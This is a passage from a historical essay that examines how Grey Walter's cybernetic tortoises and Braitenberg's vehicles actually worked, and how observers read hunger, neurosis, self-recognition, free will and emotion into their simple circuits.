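Holland found no record that a tortoise ever completed this cycle. The BBC's 1950 newsreel seems to show the first half of it. Elsie heads straight for the hutch, after viewers have heard that it runs home when its batteries begin to fail. After a careful analysis of the film, Holland concluded that somebody had almost certainly disabled the steering to produce the straight path. Without steering, a tortoise drives wherever a person has aimed it, whether the lamp is on or off. The scene is therefore no evidence that the lamp attracted Elsie, let alone that a low battery caused it to return.

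Walter's long-exposure photographs are better evidence. Elsie starts to the right of the hutch in one and to the left in another, and both trails lead inside. The trails have different shapes, which Holland attributes to the light cell's turning in only one direction. This is what one would expect if the tortoise was steering by the lamp. But the photographs don't show whether the battery was low, and the manuscript describes them with only the title "Simple goal-seeking" and a sentence about homing on a beam into the "feeding hutch". Under Walter's plan, the lamp should have repelled a tortoise with a full battery, so if the battery was full, the design failed. If it was low, the caption omits the most remarkable thing about the picture, which is that the tortoise entered the hutch when it needed to recharge.

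In *The Living Brain*, Walter called the scheme "very far from perfect" and wrote that, left to themselves, "a majority of the creatures would perish by the wayside". Some would run out of power while looking for a bright enough light, and others while struggling with obstacles or with each other. The first kind of failure is to be expected if a weak battery shortens the distance at which a tortoise can detect the hutch.

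The charger did not last long. The first hutch caught fire, and Holland blames the lamp. Its replacement also had a lamp but never had a charger. The Science Museum Group's catalogue entry for the surviving hutch, *Hutch, with internal light bulb to house a cybernetic tortoise*, dates it to 1951–1952 and mentions the bulb but no charger. UWE says the surviving tortoise was found in the original hutch, but the date and the missing charger suggest that this hutch was the replacement. According to the web page *M. speculatrix*, Elmer had plugs for charging by hand, and automatic recharging appeared only with Elsie and only briefly. Walter's 1953 building instructions include details such as the gear ratios, about 100:1 for driving and 180:1 for steering, but the text does not describe a charging circuit.

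The later hutch had stops on its floor that tripped the tortoise's power switch as it came in. In tests with the surviving machine in the 1990s, they worked on most runs. In some footage, Walter reaches in to switch the tortoise off before he closes the door. A spectator at one of these demonstrations would have seen the tortoise enter the hutch and stop, and could easily have supposed that it was feeding.

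The restored tortoise and the replicas did not tolerate glare on a weak battery, but the effect may still be possible. According to *Grey Walter's Tortoises*, it probably needs only a fine adjustment of the relay contacts and the right level of background light. That adjustment may be difficult, because relay 1 stays closed only while the first valve passes enough current, and a valve whose filament is cooling may pass less current even in the dark. If the current drops too far, the relay opens without any light, which is the opposite of what Walter needed. A builder would have to set the relay so that a weak battery made it less sensitive to light before the current fell too low to keep it closed.

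K. H. Fletcher gave a different explanation of the same behaviour in the journal *Research* in July 1951. He wrote that when the battery of a "hungry" tortoise runs down, the supply may be too weak to work the steering motor, so the tortoise stays attracted to the bright light in the hutch. In this explanation relay 1 opens as usual, but the steering motor, which gets only half power in pattern N, does not turn. The pilot lamp would distinguish the two explanations. Near the hutch lamp, it is out if Walter was right, because both relays stay closed, but it should glow if Fletcher was right, because current flows through it to the stalled motor. David Buckley's website *Grey Walter's Tortoises* raises the possibility that Fletcher had seen a tortoise do this and guessed at the cause, in which case his article would be the nearest thing to a witness's report. He may equally have heard from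 Walter what the tortoise was supposed to do and worked out a reason himself.

Other writers have described Walter's plan for recharging as if the tortoises had carried it out. *Time* said that a bright light led Elmer and Elsie to their food, the current for their batteries. Carnegie Mellon University's *Grey Walter Tortoise, Elsie*, a short photo caption, says the tortoises danced near a lighted hutch until their battery ran low and then went in. Nautilus' *The Tortoises That Inspired Modern Robotics* says the system directed the machines to a hutch to recharge. The surviving evidence supports only the part in which a tortoise goes into a lighted hutch.

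### What "hunger" adds

If the scheme had worked perfectly, someone who thought of the tortoise as hungry would have correctly expected it to tolerate light it had avoided an hour earlier, and to leave once it had recharged, without needing to know about valves. In Jennings's terms, the word "hungry" would have been useful.

Calling the tortoise hungry would also lead to mistakes. Hungry animals generally search harder and respond to fainter signs of food, whereas a tortoise with a weak battery moves more slowly, because the same battery runs its motors, and responds only to stronger light. A hungry animal also tells food from other things, but the tortoise would run up to a reading lamp as readily as to the lamp in the hutch and butt against it until the battery was flat. A tortoise with a weak battery approaches a bright lamp because it has become less sensitive to light, much as a person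 with failing eyesight might stop squinting at the sun.

Walter explained the tortoise's wandering as a search for food. In 1954 he spoke in London to a World Health Organization study group on child development, whose proceedings Tanner and Inhelder (1971) published as *Discussions on Child Development*. When somebody asked why the tortoise kept going round, he replied that it was looking for more lights, and that in a world with several chargers it would be important not to get stuck at one. He also imagined a tropical model with a shell made of photoelectric cells, which would find a wide expanse of sunlight by day and collect dew for its batteries at night. Finding more chargers is a sensible reason to build a machine that wanders, but the tortoise would wander in the same way in a room with no charger, so it did not need to have that reason itself.

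On paper, the tortoise still had a trade-off between avoiding glare and recharging. A trade-off can require no more than a single voltage that changes a single amplifier. This matters because some researchers now treat trade-offs in animals and AI systems as possible evidence of experience.

### The learning tortoise

Walter had known since his youth about the experiments in which the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov trained dogs to salivate at a sound by repeatedly presenting it just before food. According to *Grey Walter's Anticipatory Tortoises*, by the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, Walter studied conditioning with a team of Pavlov's students and briefly met Pavlov. In 1950 he designed a circuit to learn in the same way and called it CORA, for Conditioned Reflex Analogue. He announced the result in *A Machine that Learns*, published in Scientific American in August 1951, as a descendant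 of the first tortoises and named it *Machina docilis*, the teachable machine.

CORA received two stimuli in quick succession, and at first it responded only to the second. After enough repetitions, the first was enough to cause the response. To do this, a circuit has to hold a trace of the first stimulus until the second arrives and keep a running total of how often the two have occurred together. When the total is high enough, the first stimulus can trigger the response. The total also has to decay over time, since CORA, like Pavlov's dogs, needed occasional reminders to keep the habit.

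With such a circuit and a microphone, a tortoise could learn that a whistle meant light. The journalist Chapman Pincher, who reported on a conference of robot builders in Paris in January 1951, wrote that Cora did not respond to Walter's whistle at first. After twenty trials in which a torch flash quickly followed the whistle, Cora responded to the whistle alone.

Walter also trained a tortoise to associate a whistle with trouble. By his own account in London, he put a stool between the machine and its hutch, blew a police whistle and kicked the machine, repeating this about a dozen times. When he took the stool away and blew the whistle, the tortoise avoided the place as if the stool were still there. The kick set off pattern O, and after training the whistle presumably did so without a kick.

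Walter then tried to teach the tortoise two lessons at once. A British police whistle has two notes, which sound together unless someone blocks one of the slots. He fitted the tortoise with two circuits, each tuned to one note, and used one note to signal an obstacle and the other food, which for the tortoise meant light. When he sounded both notes, the effect was "almost always disastrous". The tortoise went to the dark side of the room and stayed there for about five minutes "in a sort of sulk", running in circles and not responding to stimulation.

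Walter listed three ways to relieve this condition. The gentlest was rest, and on that occasion the tortoise, left alone in the dark, eventually found its way home. He could also give it a shock by turning the circuits off and starting again. He preferred surgery, in which he cut out the learning circuit. The list follows the psychiatry of the time, when doctors gave severely disturbed patients electric shocks or a leucotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the front of the brain.

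### Whether a mobile learning tortoise existed

Historians have disagreed about how much of this happened in a moving tortoise. Boden writes that CORA worked only as a static box on the workbench and that Walter never built it into a mobile tortoise, although he seems to have intended to. She adds that he did connect it to the circuitry of a moving tortoise, so he could presumably demonstrate learning in action. The box is now in the Science Museum in London.

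Other evidence suggests that a mobile version existed briefly. *The Living Brain* has two circuit diagrams, one for a tortoise and one for the bench model. Walter told the London group that he had worked with "a moving model equipped with one of these learning devices". Pincher's article describes Cora as a red-and-black, tortoise-like creature on a tricycle undercarriage. Surviving photographs show a machine with a lamp on its back finding its way to the hutch, once around a stool and once with the stool gone. Clear patches in its shell probably let people see small neon lamps inside, and the machine may well be Elsie with extra circuits. Boden says that Walter took much of CORA from Elsie, which disappears from the record after 1951. That would explain why so little trace of the learning tortoise remains.

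The photographs are weak evidence of learning even if the machine in them is genuine. Walter used them to show that the whistle alone made the tortoise swerve where the stool had been. But tortoises often swerve when nothing is in the way, because the light cell loses its aim. He would have needed several runs with the whistle before training and several after it to separate a learned response from ordinary wandering, and no such comparison survives. The Pavlovian claim is still plausible. Walter wrote in the demonstration notes that Holland published that the ordinary tortoise cannot learn from experience "though another similar model can". Boden also mentions a follower of Walter's who built tortoises sensitive to combinations of lamp, flute and whistle.

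### What "neurosis" adds

The evidence for the neurosis is thinner than the evidence for learning, because it comes almost entirely from Walter, and his accounts differ. In 1954 he wrote that the trouble followed from sounding both notes. In a 1972 article for psychiatrists he wrote that it followed from the food note alone, at which the tortoise "dodged and dithered for minutes and became neurotic". In the earlier account, the tortoise has learned both lessons and receives contradictory instructions. In the later one, as Walter suggested, it cannot tell the notes apart, so a signal for food also sets off the response to an obstacle. A badly tuned filter would be enough to cause that, without any conflict of goals.

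The circuit also makes the tortoise's behaviour in 1954 look less strange. If the note for "obstacle" started pattern O, the tortoise would ignore light just as it does after a real collision, so sounding both notes should produce avoidance rather than a compromise between the two responses. The butting and turning could leave the machine facing away from the lamp, and once in the dark it would run in its usual loops. Only its failure to respond to stimulation for several minutes needs another explanation, perhaps a learning circuit that kept starting pattern O until its stored total had leaked away.

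Walter said in 1972 that he had not intended this reaction and that it suggested an emergent property, one the builder had not put in. He had required a good model to show such properties. Yet in February 1948, three years before he published the learning machine, the report in the Otago Daily Times credited him with a toy tortoise that would become "neurotic and sulky" if people teased it or gave it too many contradictory instructions. In quoted publicity about *M. speculatrix*, he also pictured a tortoise that hides under the sofa and comes back at a low whistle. Walter may not have designed the sulk, but he had expected one for years, so he was likely to recognise one in a machine circling in the dark.

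He was probably using the word in Pavlov's sense. Pavlov's laboratory had found that dogs could break down when experimenters set up conflicts between their reflexes, and called the result *neurosis*. According to *The science of life*, a popular survey of biology, these breakdowns were often serious and could last for months, and in one of the two main types excitation greatly outweighed inhibition. Pincher's report from Paris seems to echo the two types, since he wrote that the robots showed "hysterical panic or depressive sulkiness" when the components of their brains came into conflict. The word loosely fits the tortoise as a label for lasting disturbance after contradictory training, but the tortoise's disturbance lasted five minutes, not several months.

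The analogy between the tortoise's cures and treatments for people is weaker than it looks. Rest gives a stored charge time to leak away, switching the tortoise off erases the charge, and removing the circuit stops whatever it was doing. These cures would work on almost any fault in a learning circuit, whether or not it resembled a neurosis. Their success therefore shows that the trouble lay in what the tortoise had learned, but it is not evidence about whether shock or surgery helps people for a similar reason.

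Walter's 1972 article goes further and compares the tortoise's state with an "anxiety conflict". A person feels anxiety, usually about a harm that has not yet come. The circuit Walter described has a trace of a whistle and a running total, and neither represents harm. The tortoise does show that contradictory training can disorder behaviour in a machine that nobody thinks is anxious, so disordered behaviour after such training is not by itself evidence of anxiety in a dog.

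At the same Paris conference Norbert Wiener showed a robot called the Bed Bug, which trembled uncontrollably when someone disturbed its mechanism. Wiener said that people with Parkinson's disease had much the same tremor. This is also a medical comparison, but a physiologist can test it, because it implies that both tremors come from a similar fault in the control of movement. Walter could have made a testable claim about neurosis too, for example that a conditioned dog breaks down because two learned responses compete for one set of muscles, and that the breakdown ends when one of the responses fades. Researchers would then have known what to look for in the dog.

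## Self-recognition, free will and moods: what was read into the tortoises

Walter said that the tortoises' reaction to a mirror, like the sulk, was unplanned. He told the same London study group in 1954 that it had surprised him, although he ought to have been able to predict it. He took it for a form of self-recognition. He also credited the tortoises with free will and a social life, and newspapers described them as having moods and tastes.

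### The mirror dance

Walter fitted the pilot lamp so that people could see when the steering motor was running. The lamp goes out whenever the tortoise stops scanning and drives towards a moderate light. Suppose a scanning tortoise comes close to a mirror and its cell turns to face the lamp's reflection. Relay 2 closes, the steering stops, the machine starts forward at full speed and the lamp goes out. The reflection disappears too, so relay 2 opens, scanning resumes and the lamp comes on again. If the cell still points at the mirror, the cycle repeats, and the machine alternates between lurching forward with the lamp out and swivelling with it lit.

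The tortoise has to be close to the mirror for this to work, because the light travels to the glass and back. At one foot from the mirror, the cell receives about a quarter of the light it would get from the same bulb one foot in front of it. IEEE Spectrum gives a different explanation: the tortoise approaches its image until the reflection becomes too bright, then retreats. But the lamp is out during the approach, so there is no reflection to grow brighter.

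Walter first described the dance in *An Imitation of Life*, published in Scientific American in May 1950. Holland quotes him as writing that if an animal had jigged at its reflection in so specific a way, biologists could fairly have credited it with "a capacity for self-recognition". In *The Living Brain* the tortoise lingers before the mirror "like a clumsy Narcissus", and Walter suggested that the same behaviour in an animal might be taken as evidence of some self-awareness. According to the passage reprinted on the web page *Self-recognition and the Mirror Dance*, he even rated the machine above many higher animals, which usually treat their reflection as another animal if they respond to it at all.

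The boldest claim of self-recognition is in *Accomplishments of an Artefact*, the unpublished manuscript with the captions about moderation and discernment. It dates from 1953 or later, and Holland cannot be sure that Walter wrote it, though he thinks Walter must at least have approved it. According to the manuscript, the dance occurs "always and only in this situation" and so "may be regarded formally as being diagnostic of self-recognition". The writer omits the 1950 article's condition that the machine would have to be an animal, and suggests that recognising oneself may depend on perceiving one's effect on the environment.

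The dance would be diagnostic of self-recognition only if it appeared whenever the tortoise recognised itself and never otherwise. In theory, any light that goes out when the tortoise's photocell detects it and comes back on when the cell loses it should produce the dance. The tortoise's own reflected lamp is one such light, but someone with a torch could produce the same dance by switching it off each time the tortoise started forward. The dance does not need a mirror image either. Walter wrote in 1950 that a white surface would do, and few biologists would take an animal's response to a white wall as evidence that it recognised itself.

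The hypothesis about perceiving one's effect on the environment is more interesting than the diagnosis, but the tortoise doesn't perceive its effect. The lamp and the light at the cell affect each other, but no part of the circuit registers that they change together. The machine responds to its own lamp exactly as it would to any other. Walter's learning circuit, which kept a running total of how often two signals occurred together, could in principle have registered the connection if he had fed it the state of the lamp and the signal from the cell.

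Walter's evidence for the dance is also poor. A long-exposure photograph shows Elsie in front of a mirror, and Walter used a diagram of it in his 1954 talk. The trail swings regularly towards the mirror and away from it. Holland points out that the brightest light in the scene is the candle on the tortoise's back. A metal screen seems to have kept the candle's direct light off the cell in these photographs, but it could not have blocked the reflection. Unlike the pilot lamp, the candle stays lit whatever the tortoise does. The tortoise would therefore run at the reflected candle until it hit the mirror, back off and run at it again, and Holland thinks the trail shows this. *Self-recognition and the Mirror Dance* reaches the same conclusion from a sharper print, in which the loops have flattened bottoms with bright spots where the flat parts begin, as they would if the machine was bumping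 into something.

Another caption in the manuscript gives a further reason to doubt the photograph. Titled "Pertinacity", it describes Elsie catching sight of its own candle in a polished fire-screen and "chasing its tail" for some time before finding the real target. The writer treats this pursuit of a reflection as a distraction. If Holland is right, the picture that illustrates self-recognition shows the same thing.

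Bernarda Bryson's drawing in the 1950 article shows a much more irregular path that fits Walter's description better. But *Self-recognition and the Mirror Dance* says that the machine in the drawing is Elmer, and that the newer tortoises could no longer produce the behaviour. When the page's writer visited the replicas in Bristol in 2009, somebody told him that the team had been unable to reproduce the dance satisfactorily. This second-hand remark about copies of a later machine is the only report of a trial, and it seems to conflict with UWE's general statement that the copies reproduce the original behaviour. The circuit should be able to produce the dance, but probably only if a weak bulb closely matched the sensitivity of the cell.

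In 1970 the psychologist Gordon Gallup gave chimpanzees a better test. After they had become used to a mirror, he anaesthetised them and put dye on an eyebrow and an ear, where they could not see it directly. They touched the marks far more often with the mirror present than without it, which ruled out the possibility that they simply felt the dye. Monkeys did not show this difference. Walter could have made a similar comparison by disconnecting the pilot lamp to see whether the dance stopped. The tortoise would fail Gallup's test because its photocell registers only how bright a light is, so a mark on the shell would not change its behaviour. Passing the test requires an animal to connect what it sees in the mirror with its own body, though people still dispute what this shows about the animal's experience.

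### Free will between two lamps

Walter's evidence of free will came from a tortoise placed at equal distances from two equal lights. The test comes from an old puzzle called Buridan's ass, named after a medieval philosopher, in which a hungry donkey midway between two identical heaps of hay starves because it has no reason to prefer either. A simple light-seeking machine might seem bound to get stuck in the same way. Miessner's electric dog, with equal lamps ahead to its left and right, would have had light on both cells and rolled straight between them, much as Patten's larvae crawled straight between equal beams.

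The tortoise avoids this because it has only one cell, which points in one direction at a time. Even when two lamps are equally far away, the scanning cell detects one before the other, and the machine starts towards the first one it detects. Which lamp that is depends on where the cell is pointing at the start.

The tortoise need not end up at the lamp it catches first. Elsie's cell turned anticlockwise. Suppose it stopped on the left-hand lamp with the front wheel turned to the left of the body. The tortoise would curve left until the cell pointed past the left side of the lamp. The cell would then start scanning again and turn almost all the way round to get back to that lamp. It would meet the right-hand lamp on the way, so the tortoise might head there next. Walter warned in his demonstration notes that the result also depends on the angle of the scanner. He expected that after reaching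 one lamp the tortoise would find the light too bright and move off to the other.

The photograph of this test does show Elsie going to the candle on the left and then to the one on the right. Holland finds the second part puzzling because, for the last half of the long run between the candles, there seems to be no light in the right position to keep the machine on its course. A hidden light may explain this. *Self-recognition and the Mirror Dance* says that in some of the photographs the tortoise is heading for a light out of sight near the camera, though it does not say so of this one. A hidden light would spoil the test, which depends on having only two equally attractive lights. A candle is probably too dim to repel a tortoise, so Elsie likely left the first one because the machine lost its aim or bumped into something.

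Walter used "free will" to mean unpredictability, and one photograph cannot show that either. He would have needed to start the tortoise many times from the same spot and record how often it went left. Any variation would have come from the starting angle of the cell, and someone who measured that angle could have worked out the first move. Walter knew this, and in the notes he called the system simple and "deterministic mechanically". He left open how its choices might relate to human decisions, and concluded only that choosing between equal attractions requires no mysterious power.

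That conclusion is sound, and it refutes the idea that a tie must paralyse a machine. But it has little bearing on free will, because a tossed coin also breaks ties unpredictably. The tortoise does illustrate a less obvious point that was being discussed on the radio at the time, which is that a machine's designer may not know what it will do. *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses* (Jones, 2016), a history of BBC broadcasts about machine intelligence, recounts how the mathematician Douglas Hartree told listeners in 1951 that a computer only carries out what its programmer has thought out in advance. Alan Turing replied in the same series that someone can give a machine its orders without knowing what the consequences will be. Jones compares this with the historian Andrew Pickering's observation that someone who knows every component of a tortoise still has to run it to find out what it will do.

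### Two tortoises together

Two tortoises that meet affect each other through their pilot lamps. If each machine's cell faces the other machine at the same time, both lamps go out, both machines lose their target, and the lamps come on again. Walter described this in 1950 as a mutual oscillation that ends in "a stately retreat". If only one tortoise's cell faces the other machine, that tortoise runs at the lamp with its own lamp out, so the other has nothing to respond to and continues its loops. When the shells touch, both machines go into pattern O. This pattern keeps their steering motors running and their lamps lit, so they can attract each other again once they are clear. The Science Museum's *Tortoises and Turing* describes a similar cycle of attraction, bumping and backing away when the pair were "on good form".

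*Accomplishments of an Artefact* gives a much grander account. Under the title "Social Organisation", it describes two tortoises circling in a kind of minuet as a co-operative society. When someone turns on the light in the hutch, it says, their common goal turns co-operation into a "ruthless competition" for the source of nourishment.

The photograph that seems to match this caption shows less than the caption describes. Elmer and Elsie have what Holland calls a rather messy interaction, then Elsie crosses Elmer's track, makes several loops and heads for the hutch. Elmer's pilot lamp is too dim to leave a trail. Both machines also carry candles, and the fire-screen episode shows that a candle is bright enough to attract a tortoise. The two were therefore probably responding at least partly to lights that stayed lit throughout, so a dance in which each puts out the light that attracts the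 other cannot fully explain their movements.

"Competition" is a defensible word for what may have happened at the hutch. Biologists say that plants compete when one shades another, and a tortoise in the doorway does keep the other one out. But "ruthless" suggests that each machine was trying to beat the other. A tortoise responds to another tortoise only as a light or an obstacle, and two machines heading for one narrow entrance would jostle even if each treated the other like a chair. A Time writer who described the pair at Walter's house reported that "they take no interest in each other". This does not contradict the Science Museum, because two machines can steer by each other's lamps without taking any interest in each other.

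### The tortoise that liked women

Newspapers had described a much livelier tortoise before any tortoise existed. On 25 February 1948 Walter gave his first radio talk, *Mind and Machines*, for the BBC in the west of England. Jones found the script in the BBC's archives. In it, Walter described a mechanical pet he intended to make. It would moan at temperatures below 40 degrees, come out from under the sofa in the evening to sit by the fire, run back at a sudden noise, prefer women to men and give intruders an electric shock. He said he would challenge anyone, when it was finished, to tell whether it was alive "without prolonged observation".

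The Daily Express reported the same day that he had built it. The traits it listed are nearly identical to those in the talk, so the reporter probably worked from the talk or its script and reported a plan as fact. The story spread around the world. According to the Gisborne Herald's *Tortoise with Mechanical Brain* (1948), the tortoise purred at the door if the visitor wore silk stockings and sneaked away if it saw a suit, so even in the newspaper version its liking for women was a response to clothes.

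The press cuttings collected on the web page *M. speculatrix* include a report of 26 February from the Lethbridge Herald in Canada, in which Walter said that such a machine should be possible but that he had not yet made one. The toy tortoise that the Otago Daily Times described two days later was therefore imaginary. On 27 May the Associated Press still quoted him talking about when he would have time to build it. UWE says the work began at Easter, two months earlier, but the Associated Press story repeats phrases from his February talk and may be based partly on old material.

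By December 1949, when Walter demonstrated Elmer and Elsie, at least the Express was up to date on the machines, and Holland credits Chapman Pincher's article there with accurate technical details. Another newspaper said that toys that feed themselves, sleep and think might be in Christmas stockings in 1950. Some of the second paper's claims are garbled versions of what the tortoises did, and others seem to be left over from 1948.

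| Trait in the press | Date of report | What Elmer and Elsie had |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids bright lights | 1948 | A circuit designed for this |
| Runs towards warmth and moans in the cold | 1948 | No temperature sensor |
| Comes at the sound of a voice | 1948 | No microphone; Walter's learning machine of 1951 responded to a whistle |
| Likes women and dislikes men | 1948 | Nothing that could tell them apart |
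| Sulks for days after contradictory instructions | 1948 | Nothing that could store an instruction; Walter later reported a five-minute sulk in a learning tortoise |
| Climbs stairs | 1949 | A switch that treats a steep slope as an obstacle |
| Recharges from the light in the room | 1949 | A lamp to guide Elsie to a charger in the hutch |
| Dances a jig | 1949 | Possibly the mirror dance |

The whistle raises the same doubt as the sulk. Three years before Walter published an account of a machine that could learn to respond to a whistle, he had described a tortoise that came out at a low one. He may have built the machine to match his earlier description, which is a reasonable way to work.

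### How seriously Walter spoke

Much of this was obviously meant to amuse. Walter gave the machines a mock-Latin species name, *Machina speculatrix*. In what is probably the earliest surviving picture of Elsie, a notice above the hutch gives the habitat as the west of England and asks people not to feed the machines. His demonstration notes open with the *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* pun about a turtle called Tortoise "because he taught us". Holland writes that many of Walter's contemporaries disapproved of his showmanship. The sentence about Narcissus may not be in Walter's own words, because his son Nicolas wrote that Walter's father, a former newspaper editor, had written both of Walter's books from Walter's notes and conversations. Nautilus quoted the line as if it came from the 1950 Scientific American article, which makes a literary flourish look like a scientific report.

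But he was partly serious. In 1954 he repeated the claim about the mirror to specialists in child development, saying that the response occurred always and only when the machine was reacting to itself. He also usually defined mental terms in ways that an observer could check. Free will meant unpredictability, and discernment meant a distinction between "effective and ineffective behaviour". Jennings had treated choice and fear in the same way half a century earlier. These definitions let Walter say that a tortoise had discernment without claiming that it felt anything.

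The drawback is that readers still take the words in their ordinary sense. The philosopher Wolfe Mays, in *Can Machines Think?*, made this complaint in the early 1950s about Turing, who had redefined "thinking" in terms of an imitation game but still wrote of machines that make decisions and receive punishments. Mays wanted machines described only in the language of physics, to avoid "animism". He argued that what matters is "not what it does, but how it does it", and that a man who picks the Derby winner with a pin has not exercised judgement. His argument fits the mirror dance, because the explanation of how the tortoise produces it includes nothing that the word "recognition" would describe. It is weaker as a general ban on describing machines in mental terms, because Mays relied partly on a dictionary that defines a machine as lacking consciousness, and a definition cannot show what any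 particular machine lacks.

The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had mocked the tortoise on the BBC in September 1949, without naming Walter and before the press had seen Elmer and Elsie. According to Jones, Jefferson granted that someone could build a tortoise that seemed to dislike cold and damp and to be frightened by loud noises, and that the credulous might take it for an animal. He thought a real tortoise would find it "a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate". His list of traits matches the radio talk of 1948, so he was probably attacking the imaginary machine described there. His joke suggests a fair test, since a companion could make the prolonged observation that Walter had excluded from his challenge. But failing it would show only that the machine was a poor imitation of a tortoise, and an unsociable animal might fail too.

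Donald MacKay, a physicist, belonged with Walter to the Ratio Club, a dining club for British researchers interested in cybernetics. In *From Mechanism to Mind*, he argued that an artificial organism could in principle pass any test for a mind that looks only at what it does, and that passing wouldn't guarantee it had a mind. If he was right, a more careful description of a tortoise's dance could not make the dance "diagnostic" of self-recognition in the full sense.

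Historians have looked to Walter's wider aims to understand what he meant. Rhodri Hayward's *The Tortoise and the Love-Machine* (2002) traces how he went from being an expert in recording brain waves, a technique that seemed useless and suspect, to being a "self-styled crucial mediator" between very different fields. That role gave him a reason to choose words that doctors, engineers and newspaper readers would all understand, such as "self-recognition". This helps to explain his choice of words, but he may also have meant them sincerely.

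Pickering (2008), in *Brains, Selves and Spirituality in the History of Cybernetics*, describes *The Living Brain* as partly a down-to-earth, materialist story. In his broader account of British cybernetics, the machines matter because they show a world that people cannot fully know in advance and must learn about by interacting with it. The tortoises fit this account well, since the mirror dance came from a lamp that Walter had added for another purpose. But Pickering concedes that no cybernetician told this story explicitly in writing. It is an interpretation of what the machines can teach, so it is weak evidence of what Walter meant when he called one of them discerning.

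Holland considers some of Walter's comments over-interpretations, but also credits Walter with being the first to build a robot that challenged observers to describe its behaviour without biological terms. Walter could do this himself when he wanted to. In the demonstration notes he explained obstacle avoidance as two valves passing signals back and forth. In the same passage he called the tortoise "very pertinacious" and "quite discerning", because it does not respond to a light, however attractive, while it is in trouble, which is an effect of the same exchange between the valves.

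## Braitenberg's fearful, aggressive and loving vehicles

Valentino Braitenberg built a book on the difference between describing a circuit and praising its discernment, a difference Walter did not dwell on. In *Vehicles: Experiments in Synthetic Psychology* (1984), he specifies the wiring of a small machine, asks the reader to imagine it moving about, and describes it as an onlooker would. He then changes a wire or two and shows how the onlooker's description would change.

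Braitenberg (1926–2011) came from Bolzano in northern Italy and trained in Rome as a neurologist and psychiatrist. On research visits in the 1950s he went to Yale, where he met Wiener and other founders of cybernetics, according to the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics' *Structure and Function of Natural Neural Networks*. *Structural aspects of biological cybernetics* (van Hemmen, Schüz and Aertsen, 2014) reports that books by Wiener and by the information theorists Shannon and Weaver had hit him "like a thunderbolt". He taught cybernetics in Naples and in 1968 became a co-director of the new Max Planck Institute in Tübingen. He worked as an anatomist, counting cells and fibres in the brains of mice, and he helped to show that every fibre between a fly's eye and the first visual centre behind it has an exact origin and destination.

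Many nerve fibres cross from one side of the body to the other, and Braitenberg spent much effort on what these crossings might do. Negrello (2013), in *Valentino Braitenberg*, traces the vehicles to a 1965 article in which Braitenberg studied the crossings and how animals move in response to a stimulus. A Max Planck Society magazine profile suggests that an observation about computers also motivated him. They were too complex to understand from the outside, even though somebody must have thought them through completely to build them. The same might be true of brains, and the book turns this idea into a law that inventing a mechanism is easier than inferring one by watching.

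### Dissolving the problem of mind

The book presents 14 types of imaginary vehicle of increasing complexity. In a review of the book, *Hume on Wheels, or, One Must Imagine Frankenstein Happy*, Shalizi (1997) calls them thought experiments but adds that people could build them all, and had built very similar devices in the 1940s and 1950s. Braitenberg wrote that he wanted to "let the problem of mind dissolve in your mind". He said it had dissolved for him while he was counting fibres in the fly and synapses in the mouse, when difficulties left over from his earlier, naive philosophical approach disappeared.

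Dissolving a problem means no longer finding it puzzling, which is different from answering it. Someone who wonders how a mere mechanism could flee from a thing or seek it out may stop wondering after seeing two wires produce both. This works well for the puzzle about purposeful behaviour, but the wires don't make it any less puzzling whether anything feels fear while it flees. Shalizi, who enjoyed the book, admitted that he already held its views before reading it and couldn't say how it would persuade someone who rejected them.

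In a passage quoted in teaching notes from the University of Sussex, Braitenberg predicted that we would be tempted to use psychological language for the vehicles, although "there is nothing in these vehicles that we have not put in ourselves". This is plainly true of the parts but less true of the behaviour, because mathematicians later found movements in Vehicle 2b that are hard to foresee from its two wires. The remark also does not prove that the vehicles feel nothing, since a builder may not know everything that follows from the parts. But the wires account for everything the onlooker saw, so the movements alone are no evidence of feeling, as Loeb had argued from the electric dog.

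Unlike Loeb, Braitenberg did not want to ban talk of goals. In a 1992 manifesto, which van Hemmen and colleagues reprint, he expected that thought and behaviour would eventually be explained mathematically, in a language like that of physics. But he added that brain science and engineering, unlike physics, deal with goal-directed functions.

### Vehicle 1

Vehicle 1 has one sensor at the front and one motor at the back. The more the sensor detects, the faster the motor runs. If the sensor responds to temperature, the vehicle moves fast in hot places and slowly in cold ones. Teaching notes from Sarah Lawrence College say it therefore appears to like the cold. It cannot steer, but friction and other disturbances push it off a straight path, so it wanders.

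The vehicle appears to like the cold because it spends more time there. Suppose it moves at 4 centimetres a second in the warm half of a pond and 1 centimetre a second in the cold half, and covers the same distance in both. It then spends four fifths of its time in the cold half. Someone who looks at the pond now and then will usually find it there and may conclude that it prefers cold water, although it never turns towards the cold and cannot compare two places.

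Braitenberg expected the onlooker to call even this vehicle "ALIVE", because "you have never seen a particle of dead matter move around quite like that" (quoted in *Braitenberg's "Vehicles"*, notes for a Brown University robotics course).

### Coward, aggressor, lover and explorer

Vehicle 2 has two sensors at the front and two motors at the back, one for each wheel. Its connections are excitatory, so a stronger signal makes the motor run faster. In Vehicle 2a the connections are uncrossed, so each sensor drives the motor on its own side. When a lamp is to the left, the left sensor receives more light, the left wheel turns faster than the right one, and the vehicle turns right, away from the lamp. It slows down as the light fades. Vehicle 2b has the same parts, but its connections are crossed, so the left sensor drives the right motor. The right wheel now turns faster, and the vehicle turns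 left towards the lamp and speeds up until it hits the lamp.

Braitenberg wrote that both vehicles "DISLIKE" the source. Vehicle 2a grows restless near it and escapes, so he called it a "COWARD". Vehicle 2b turns towards the source and hits it hard, "as if it wanted to destroy" it, so he called it "AGGRESSIVE, obviously".

Braitenberg then remarked that both characters could do with improvement and made the connections inhibitory, so that a stronger signal slows the motor. The motors now need a drive of their own, because an inhibitory wire can only slow them. Vehicle 3a has uncrossed inhibitory wires. With the lamp on the left, the left wheel slows more than the right, so the vehicle turns left towards the lamp, loses speed as it approaches and comes to rest facing it. Vehicle 3b has crossed inhibitory wires and turns away. Braitenberg wrote that both vehicles "LIKE" the source, and that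 Vehicle 3a "LOVES" it and stays close by "in quiet admiration", while Vehicle 3b is an "EXPLORER" that watches for stronger sources.

| Vehicle | Wires | Connection | Path when a lamp stands to one side | Braitenberg's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | Uncrossed | Excitatory | Turns away, fast near the lamp and slower as it leaves | Coward |
| 2b | Crossed | Excitatory | Turns towards the lamp and speeds up until it hits it | Aggressive |
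| 3a | Uncrossed | Inhibitory | Turns towards the lamp, slows down and stops facing it | Loves the source |
| 3b | Crossed | Inhibitory | Turns away, slow near the lamp and faster as it leaves | Explorer |

### The four cases in numbers

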